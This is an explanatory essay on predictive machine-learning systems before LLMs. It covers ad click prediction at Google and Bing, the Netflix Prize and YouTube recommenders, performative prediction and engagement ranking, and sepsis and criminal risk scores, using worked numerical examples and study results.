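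Neural networks handle unfamiliar pairs by turning each feature into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training tends to give features with similar effects similar embeddings, so what the model learns about "car" can carry over to "vehicle". By 2017 Bing used a neural network in production, but it also kept logistic regression, which captured rare exceptions better, and fed its predictions into the network. The network had only one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output). Ling and colleagues found that extra layers improved accuracy substantially on past data, but the gain in live traffic was poor and unstable. Their best result came from adding decision trees that corrected the network's errors, which raised AUC by nearly 0.9% on past data and increased clicks in live traffic.

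By 2022 Google's search ads used a deeper neural network. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had billions of weights, was trained on more than 100 billion examples, and handled over 100,000 requests a second. It kept much of the 2013 design, still training mainly on log loss, using each example once in chronological order, and updating as new clicks arrived.

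Google's engineers also decided against attention, the central component of the transformers used in LLMs. They acknowledged that attention might represent language best, but they got a better balance of accuracy and computation from simple features, such as pairs of adjacent word pieces. One reason was that searches and ad headlines are short.

Anil and colleagues were also cautious about language models because the auction requires precise predictions. For the search "yarn for sale", they imagine one shop's ad with a predicted CTR of 15.3% and another's with 10.4%. A general language model might identify both shops as relevant, but they argue that nobody should expect it to produce such exact numbers. The right numbers also change over time. These arguments concern the language models and costs of 2022, so they do not settle whether later models could help.

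The deeper network made predictions less reproducible. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data, could be equally accurate on average while their individual predictions differed by as much as 20%. One copy might give an ad a CTR of 2.7% and the other 3.3%, which changes the price and could change the winner. An engineer might also see an improvement that disappeared after retraining. Google reduced the typical difference to below 10% by replacing a sharp corner in one of the network's functions with a smooth curve.

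### Small gains and large sums

Anil and colleagues report the effects of several changes to the 2022 model. They measured accuracy with a version of AUC that compares ads shown for the same search, and counted any difference above 0.1% as significant.

| Change | Gain in accuracy | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Also training the model to rank clicked ads above unclicked ones | 0.81% | about 1% |
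| Also training it to match a larger model's predictions | 0.41–0.46% | under 1%, excluding the larger model |
| A more sophisticated method of adjusting the weights | 0.44% | 10% |
| Layers that multiply features together | 0.18% | 3% |
| Doubling the number of hidden layers | 0.13% | 36% |

Companies pursue such small gains because each one applies to an enormous number of auctions. Google sometimes had dozens of engineers working on a single prediction task. Ling and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, write that a 0.1% improvement in accuracy would earn Bing hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is surprisingly large. If revenue rose only in proportion to accuracy, Bing would need $200 billion in revenue to gain $200 million. Either revenue responds much more strongly to accuracy than that, or the estimate is too high. In the auction example, one wrong CTR reduced revenue by a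 quarter, so a strong response is possible, but a 0.1% change in average accuracy is a far smaller error.

Small gains can also accumulate quickly. A team that reduced its model's loss by 0.4% twenty times in a year would lower it by about 8% in total. An outsider who compared only the first and last models might take this for a breakthrough.

Methods from other parts of AI often failed to help. Google tried dropout, which randomly hides some inputs during training and had improved image recognition. It brought no benefit for ads and usually made the predictions worse. McMahan and colleagues think this happened because ad data are already sparse, so hiding inputs mainly throws away information. Nine years later, Anil and colleagues still found that improvements from research papers rarely carried over directly to a working ad system.

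### Click prediction and the five criteria

Nobody outside these companies can apply the ten-year test for a jump. Click logs are private, and CTRs vary by country and time of day, so companies report improvements relative to their own current model instead of scores on a shared scale. Google measured the 11.2% gain from separate learning rates against an otherwise identical model with a single rate, not against the whole earlier trend, so the gain isn't clear evidence of a jump. Neural networks don't seem to have brought a jump either, since Bing added a small one to its existing models and gained little from making it deeper. The published results are only weak evidence that there were no jumps, because companies might not publish their biggest advances.

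The same lack of data makes it impossible to test whether the pace of progress changed. Google's figures from 2013 and 2022 cannot show a slowdown because they use different measures. The 1% that Google called large in 2013 is a change in the share of wrongly ordered pairs, while the 0.1% it called significant in 2022 concerns a different version of AUC.

The evidence is much clearer that these models did not become broader. Each did one job, and in 2013 Google's engineers maintained hundreds of active models for dozens of separate problems, including search ads and display ads. In 2022 the search ads model was more accurate and more complex, but it still produced the probability of a click. If there was a difference in kind, it came when search engines began to use predicted click-through rates to allocate and price ads, well before the neural networks.

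A handful of companies decided whether to adopt click prediction, and the people who saw the ads had no say. Advertisers had some choice, since they could take their money elsewhere. The method had an obvious financial benefit, but it did not spread to every large search engine at once. Yahoo was still ignoring click-through rates four years after Google's auction opened.

The use of data and computation rose. Google's models went from billions of training examples to more than 100 billion, and from one layer of weights to many. But doubling the number of hidden layers in the 2022 model improved it by only 0.13%, while changing what the model was trained to do improved it six times as much and required a small fraction of the additional computation.

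## Recommending videos, films and products

A recommender system selects and orders items for a user by predicted response. A search engine can place ads based on what the user has just typed, but a recommender system often has no request to work from. YouTube's home page, for example, shows a handful of videos chosen from millions to somebody who hasn't searched for anything. The best clue is usually what that person, and people with similar habits, watched before.

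Collaborative filtering needs no description of a film or product, only a record of who bought, watched or rated what. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, say that this method is generally more accurate than matching users to items by the items' characteristics. The internet radio service Pandora used such characteristics, which trained analysts scored by hand for each song. Collaborative filtering has a "cold start" problem because a new film has no ratings and a new customer has no history.

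Amazon made an item-to-item version familiar to shoppers. Its program worked out in advance which products the same customers tended to buy, instead of searching for customers with similar tastes. Suppose 40% of the people who bought a tent also bought a camping stove, while only 1% of all customers bought one. The stove is then a good suggestion for the next person who buys a tent, and the program only has to look it up.

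### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 500,000 customers. The ratings covered more than 17,000 films, so about 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Contestants had to predict about three million further ratings that the company kept secret.

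The most successful method was matrix factorisation, which fills in a table of ratings by describing every film and every person with a few numbers. A tiny table with one gap is enough to show how it works:

| | *Space Battle* | *Car Chase* | *Quiet Drama* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cara | 4 | ? | 2 |

The average of the eight known ratings is 3. Each film gets a number (2 for *Space Battle*, 1 for *Car Chase* and -2 for *Quiet Drama*), and so does each person (1 for Ana, -1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cara). Multiplying a person's number by a film's number and adding the average reproduces every known rating. The same calculation predicts that Cara would give *Car Chase* 3 + 0.5 × 1, or 3.5 stars.

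The numbers seem to measure action, but nobody has to label them that way. The program starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects them after each rating. If Ana starts at 0.5 and *Space Battle* at 1, the program predicts 3.5 stars, which is 1.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, it raises Ana's number by 0.1 × 1.5 × 1, to 0.65, and the film's number by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.5, to 1.075. The prediction rises to 3.7. The program repeats this many times for all the ratings.

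Real models used perhaps 20 to 100 numbers for each film and each person. They multiplied each of the person's numbers by the film's matching number and added up the results. They also adjusted for how generous each rater was and how well liked each film was. Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, who tends to rate films 0.3 stars below average. If the average film gets 3.7 stars and *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more, the first estimate of Joe's rating is 3.9, before the model adjusts for his particular tastes. A penalty on large numbers kept the models from fitting a few ratings too closely.

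Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Its own system scored 0.9514 stars, so the target, a 10% improvement, was 0.8563. Koren's team had improved on Netflix's score by 8.43% by the time of the first yearly prize in 2007, and a merged team that included it reached 9.46% in 2008. A larger merger, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won the grand prize in 2009 (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*).

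Netflix's own score is the only data point from before the contest, so there is no earlier trend from which to measure a jump, even though the results look like a sudden break followed by two slow years on a graph. The contest also changed the inputs by releasing a dataset orders of magnitude larger than earlier public ones, which more than 48,000 teams downloaded. The entries that won the yearly prizes combined over 100 sets of predictions, which suggests that much of the gain came from accumulating small improvements.

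### YouTube's two networks

YouTube also used matrix factorisation before it moved to deep learning, meaning neural networks with several layers. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the new system, which served more than a billion users. It had about a billion parameters and trained on hundreds of billions of examples. One network narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and another ranked them.

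#### Choosing candidates

The engineers treated the choice of candidates as a classification problem with a separate class for each video. Given a user's history, which video will the user watch next? The network turned the user's recent activity, location and device into a list of 256 numbers, u. Each video i had its own list, v_i. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gave a score, written v_i · u, which the network converted into a probability:

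P(next video is i) = e^(v_i · u) / sum of e^(v_j · u) over all videos j

If there were only three videos, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

YouTube's network turned scores into probabilities for a million videos, using the same formula that a language model uses for the words in its vocabulary. The engineers also took part of the design from the continuous bag of words, an older kind of language model that predicts a word from the average of the embeddings of the words around it. YouTube's network averaged the embeddings of up to 50 recently watched videos, and did the same for recent searches.

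Averaging discards the order of events, which would be a serious loss in a sentence but had an advantage for YouTube. Suppose a user has just searched for "taylor swift". A network given this search as the user's last action would predict the videos on the search results page, and would probably be right. But Covington and Adams found that repeating a user's last search page on the home page performed very poorly.

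Calculating the formula's denominator over a million videos for every training example would be slow. The engineers instead compared the watched video with a few thousand others drawn at random, and corrected for the sampling. This made training more than 100 times faster. When a user opened YouTube, the system needed only the videos with the highest scores, not their exact probabilities, so it could use a fast search for the nearest matches.

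Much of the work lay in choosing what the network should learn from:

- It learned to predict the next video a user watched, not one picked at random from the user's history, because people tend to watch a series in order.
- Every user contributed the same number of examples, so a small group of very active users couldn't dominate.
- The examples included videos that people found without YouTube's recommendations. Otherwise new videos would have struggled to surface.
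- Each example carried its age. Without this, the network would have predicted a video's average popularity over several weeks, when users wanted to know what was good today.

#### Ranking by watch time

The other network required a definition of a good recommendation. Clicks were a poor measure because they rewarded misleading titles. Suppose 10% of people shown video A click on it and watch for 20 seconds, while 4% of people shown video B click on it and watch for 300 seconds. Ranking by click-through rate puts A first, even though A averages 2 seconds of viewing per showing and B averages 12.

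YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time, using a slightly modified form of logistic regression, the method in Google's 2013 ad model. If the model's total is s, then e^s is its estimate of the odds, the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. YouTube weighted each click by how long the user then watched, while each non-click still counted once.

Suppose 1,000 showings of a video lead to 20 clicks with an average watch time of 300 seconds. Weighted by watch time, the clicks add up to 6,000. Dividing by the 980 non-clicks gives odds of about 6.1, close to the true average of 6 seconds per showing. The odds are a good estimate of watch time only when clicks are rare. If half of the showings led to a click, the method would give 300 seconds when the true average was 150.

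The Morning Paper's summary of the work, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), notes that the ranking network used hundreds of features, which engineers still spent considerable effort preparing by hand. The network predicted watch time better than the earlier linear and tree-based methods, and both networks improved as they became wider and deeper.

#### Offline and live results

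The engineers used past data to guide development, but relied on live experiments to decide whether a change was worth keeping. In a live experiment, or A/B test, the company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares measures such as watch time. The results did not always match those from past data. For example, the choice of what to predict had a large effect on live results but was very hard to assess from past data. Bing's engineers had the same problem with their click model.

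### Was deep learning a jump?

Covington and Adams describe the improvements from deep learning as "dramatic" and the change across Google as a "fundamental paradigm shift". But one of their experiments suggests the improvement was more gradual. A version of the candidate network with no hidden layers performed much like the old matrix factorisation system. Accuracy on past data then rose as the engineers added layers, up to four, until each new layer helped less and training became difficult.

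This experiment compares versions of one system, so it cannot show how many years of earlier progress the new networks equalled. YouTube also changed its features, training examples and ranking goal, and these choices affected live results. Deep learning clearly helped, but the published evidence doesn't establish a ten-year jump or a faster pace afterwards.

YouTube's new system also doesn't show a difference in kind, at least for the trained models. One network still found candidate videos and the other still ranked them. The method was more general, since Google's teams could now use similar networks and the same software for very different problems, but each team still had to train its own model. More than a billion people received YouTube's new model without deciding to adopt it.

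### When a prediction changes the outcome

A recommender's predictions determine which videos people are shown and can therefore watch, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. In an example from a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road.

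Suppose 10% of users would watch a video if YouTube gave it no special prominence. Suppose also that YouTube displays the video more prominently when the predicted rate is higher, which adds half of the predicted rate to the actual rate. The first model predicts 10%, and the display raises the actual rate to 15%. YouTube retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and the actual rate rises to 17.5%. After further rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

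Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, since retraining it on the data it produces would return the same model. Its forecast is perfectly accurate, even though half of the viewing comes from the promotion. A recommender's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its predictions match what people would have chosen without it.

Retraining does not always converge. If the display added more than the predicted rate, each round's rate would be higher than the last until it reached a ceiling. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is suitably curved and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data.

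The economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that anyone could make valid economic forecasts, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy. Later scholars answered that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast must match the outcome it causes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, and efficient to find, however the predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. Some predictions are even made so that they will fail, such as a warning that helps a patient avoid an illness, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses.

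The field has since moved towards designing for this effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding methods for producing models that work well on the data they bring about.

### Choosing videos for their consequences

Ranking by watch time still considers only one video at a time. Suppose a user would watch video A for 10 minutes and then leave. Video B lasts 3 minutes but starts a series that she would watch for another 20. A system that considers only the next video chooses A. If the system also counts later viewing, at 90% of its value, B is worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 minutes, compared with 10 for A, so it chooses B.

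Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximize the total reward that follows. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied it to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Each action was to recommend one video out of millions. The system kept a running summary of the user's watch history and used it to assign every video a probability of being chosen. Its training algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of a choice in proportion to the reward that followed.

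YouTube's records came from other recommenders, which had made different choices. To correct for this, the engineers weighted each recorded recommendation by the new system's probability of making it divided by the old system's. If the old system recommended a video 2% of the time in some situation and the new one would do so 10% of the time, the example gets a weight of five.

They made another correction because YouTube recommends several videos at once. If the system draws K videos independently and each draw has a probability p of picking a certain video, that video appears with a probability of 1 - (1 - p)^K. The rate at which this rises with p is

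K × (1 - p)^(K - 1)

and the engineers multiplied each update by this amount. With 10 draws, it is about 9.9 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, but only 0.02 for one with a probability of 50%. The more likely video is almost certain to appear already, so there is little reason to promote it further.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result inside an already sophisticated production system. The survey also describes the learned system's limited role as one of many sources of candidates, which a separate model ranked. YouTube judged the system by how long users spent watching. In separate live experiments on YouTube, another method that estimated each recommendation's long-term value significantly increased engagement compared with recommendations based only on the immediate response.

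Weighting one recommendation at a time does not account for how earlier recommendations affect which situations a user reaches. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the weights over several steps to include this effect. This probably makes training noisier, because ten steps with a weight of 2 each would make one session count 1,024 times.

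So YouTube's live system was choosing actions for their later consequences two years before GPT-3. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents too, but YouTube's system had a much narrower range of actions because it could only nominate videos.

### Does engagement ranking change people?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on the risks of AI, has argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users' preferences than by serving them. If it makes those preferences more predictable, it can more easily find something users will click on. On this view, political extremism could be a side effect, since people with extreme views may be easier to predict.

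Perdomo and colleagues give a simple model that shows how such an incentive could arise, although they do not present it as a test of Russell's claim. In an example with two groups of users, one group would choose political videos 70% of the time and the other 30%. For every percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the recommendations push actual choices 0.2 points in the same direction. Repeated retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. A system that minimised its error while allowing for its own influence would instead predict 83% and 17%. The actual rates would then be about 77% and 23%, so the predictions would be off by nearly 7 points. The average squared error would still fall from 0.188 to 0.183, because people whose choices are more lopsided are easier to predict.

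A model that only learns to predict past clicks gets no reward for this kind of influence. Reinforcement learning over long periods could reward it, and so could a company that keeps whichever version performs best in live tests. But training a system to maximise watch time does not reward predictability for its own sake. If surprising people kept them watching longer, the system would learn to surprise them.

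Field evidence is clearer about what engagement ranking shows people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all the tweets in random order. They registered their main hypotheses in advance.

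They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | -0.17 |
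| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | -0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, but the last row suggests that engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

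When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because this removed tweets from the other political side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better. Their participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes.

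Evidence on lasting change is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. They also cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through a chain of recommendations.

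Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects on attitudes. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, using a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. Showing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more cooled them by a similar amount. In a seven-week experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from a chronological to a ranked feed moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, possibly because people kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced to them. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between parties.

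The asymmetry on X may help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where turning off the ranking could not undo years of exposure to it. It also fits the idea that recommendations affect later choices. But none of these experiments measured whether people became more predictable, which is different from whether their opinions changed. A platform could test that part of Russell's claim by randomly giving new users a ranked or a chronological feed for a year. It would then offer both groups the same randomly chosen videos and check whether a single fixed model predicted the ranked group's choices more accurately.

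## Risk scores that decide about individuals

Courts and hospitals use predictions to decide how to treat a particular person, as lenders do with credit scores. In many American courts, a program called COMPAS estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and judges can use the estimate when deciding whom to hold before trial. Hospital software estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours.

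*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "predictive optimisation" for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. The term excludes programs that send police to certain streets, because they make no decisions about individuals. It also excludes programs that copy the past choices of college admissions officers, because they learn from human judgement and not from how the students later performed.

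### From a score to an alarm

A hospital that uses a sepsis score has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software alerts a nurse or doctor. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. The same model could give any of these results:

| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 10 | 370 | 14% |
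| Medium | 42 | 28 | 112 | 27% |
| High | 21 | 49 | 21 | 50% |

The best row depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from the patient data. The hospital should choose the low threshold if a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the medium threshold if it is as bad as 10, and the high threshold if it is as bad as 3.

The results also depend on how common the outcome is. The medium threshold flags 60% of sepsis patients and 12% of the others. In a hospital where 7 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, it would produce about 4 correct alarms and 120 false ones for every 1,000 patients, so about 3% of alarms would be correct. Courts have had the same problem with the Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial. Its developers built it from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues report that in some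 places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The thresholds therefore led courts to detain too many people.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals run on. Its sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted from about 2018, was a logistic regression, the same basic method as Google's 2013 click model. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and a coin toss would score 0.5.)

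Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the hospital stays divided as follows:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
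| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had already started antibiotics in time for all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending doctors and nurses (statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably add to them.

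The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came partly from different definitions of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order looks accurate in the records but gives the doctor little new information. In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals, the model appeared accurate if researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024)).

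Michigan was not the only place where the model performed poorly, although it did better in some others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

#### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic told Becker's that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version replaced logistic regression with boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, and let each hospital tune the model on its own patients.

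Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. This is a real improvement, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it came from the trees, because the new version was also tuned locally and trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to evaluate it.

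The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems. A score of 30 would therefore set off an alarm in Michigan but not in Cleveland. The test left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts save lives.

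Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so that its alerts could not influence the staff (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89. But two thirds of these were emergency visits that ended without admission, and such patients seldom have sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers applied.

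### Objections to predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think the sepsis model's problems are typical. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimisation, and examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, a child-maltreatment score and a hiring tool. They checked each against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. Partial evidence could come from a similar system or from their own analysis, so the result makes every objection plausible in each case but doesn't show that the objections are equally serious across cases.

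Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students might have the same risk score for dropping out of school, one because she is failing and the other because his family is moving away. Extra tuition could help her but not him. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes reoffending more likely.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues found no such problem among the real cases they analysed. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) goes further and proposes that developers design and evaluate these systems as interventions rather than as isolated prediction tasks.

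Two more objections concern the data. Courts want to predict crime, but they only have records of arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. Past treatment can also distort the data. One hospital model rated asthma patients as lower risk because the intensive care they often received had improved their outcomes.

The accuracy of predictions about people's lives may also have a low limit. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a linear model with two facts about a defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. If the other 135 add almost nothing, a more powerful method has little extra information to use.

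Errors can fall unequally on different groups even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. Group A has 500 people with a high score, and group B has 200. Of the people who would not reoffend, the court wrongly flags 200 of 600 in group A (33%) but 80 of 720 in group B (11%). No adjustment can remove this difference while keeping the scores calibrated, unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

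The last two objections are about how people respond to the score. Some try to game it. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree with statements about using violence, and the better answer is easy to guess. Others want to challenge a wrong decision, which requires an explanation and somebody to hear the appeal. Providing both would cancel much of the saving that made the system attractive. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and that where accurate prediction isn't possible, a lottery among qualified applicants may be better.

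### The comparison with human judgement

A risk score that predicts poorly can still be more accurate than the person it replaces. Psychologists have compared simple formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only a few of the studies. Formulas are also consistent, giving the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas a judge's answer might change with tiredness.

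Several of the objections also apply to human decisions. A judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend also learns mostly from arrests and cannot foresee a crime committed on impulse. Showing that COMPAS is inaccurate therefore does not by itself show that courts should stop using it.

The evidence for scores is weaker in some cases than the general finding suggests. Dressel and Farid found that people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. In the Michigan hospitals, doctors treated most of the flagged sepsis patients without needing the alert. The general finding also concerns only accuracy, so it does not address the objection that the decision itself may be the wrong one.

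### Why simple methods lasted

FICO, which produces the best-known American credit score, tried complex machine-learning models and found them only slightly better than simpler regression models. It kept regression because people could interpret it. Google valued slight gains in click prediction, but it didn't have to explain its predictions to anyone. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is much easier with a model that has a few dozen fixed weights.

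Liability is probably another reason institutions keep older formulas. A lender accused of discrimination, or a hospital sued over a missed diagnosis, has to defend its method to people who did not build it, and a formula with a long record is easier to defend than a new one that is 1% more accurate.

Testing a replacement is also slow. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, whereas a click is recorded within seconds. Mass General Brigham trained Epic's new sepsis model on patients from early 2023 and tested it silently from March to August 2024 before considering whether to show the alerts to staff. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Epic had stopped selling its original one-size-fits-all model. Yet in August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original, compared with 95 on the new version. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two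 of the critics of predictive optimisation, later drew on this case to argue that AI is a "normal technology" that spreads slowly.

Some risk scores use more complex methods. The lending company Upstart sells machine-learning models that it says are significantly more accurate than traditional ones, and Epic switched to tree-based models.

### Risk scores and the five criteria

The improvement in Epic's model is not evidence of a ten-year jump. The model has only one earlier version, so there is no trend to project, and that version's AUC varied more between hospitals than the average AUC changed between versions. Two versions are also too few to test whether the pace of improvement changed. COMPAS and FICO have longer histories, but a two-variable rule nearly matches COMPAS, which hardly suggests rapid progress.

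Each score does one job, and the new sepsis model does the same job as the old one. Hospitals adopted the model faster than its quality justified, probably because it came with software they already had. Patients had no part in the choice. The training data also stayed small. Mass General Brigham trained its local version on about 250,000 encounters, which is fewer than Epic used for the original and tiny compared with the training data for Google's ad models.

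### Language models beside the scores

Most sepsis scores use only structured data, such as temperature and laboratory results. An LLM can also read doctors' notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added an LLM to COMPOSER, an existing sepsis model at the University of California San Diego.

COMPOSER still gives every patient a score between 0 and 1. The system sends an alert for scores above 0.75 without using the LLM, and sends none for scores below 0.5. For scores in between, the LLM searches the notes for symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculator uses these symptoms to rank the possible diagnoses. In these cases, the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

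| Test on past patients | Sepsis cases caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| LLM alone | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| COMPOSER with the LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% |

In live use on 754 emergency encounters, the combined system caught 70.8% of cases, and 58.2% of its alarms were correct. It reduced false alarms much more than Epic's new model did, although the hospitals and patients differed and the live test lasted six weeks in two emergency departments. The LLM that performed poorly alone was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that later systems have far surpassed.

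Researchers still disagree about whether a stronger LLM could replace a risk score. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) favours models trained on a hospital's own data. *ClinicRealm*, a 2026 comparison that includes newer reasoning models, challenges that view. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (2026) calls the findings mixed and adds that hospitals also have to consider cost, safety and how much data each approach needs.

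These studies cover only hospitals, where a doctor can check an alert by examining the patient. Lenders cannot check whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so it would be harder to tell whether an LLM had improved their decisions.

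## Language models in translation, email and search before ChatGPT

The closest predecessors of LLMs are older language models. Google used them in its translation service from the 2000s, and later in Gmail and its search engine, so hundreds of millions of people had used a language model before ChatGPT existed, most of them probably without knowing it.

### Counting words

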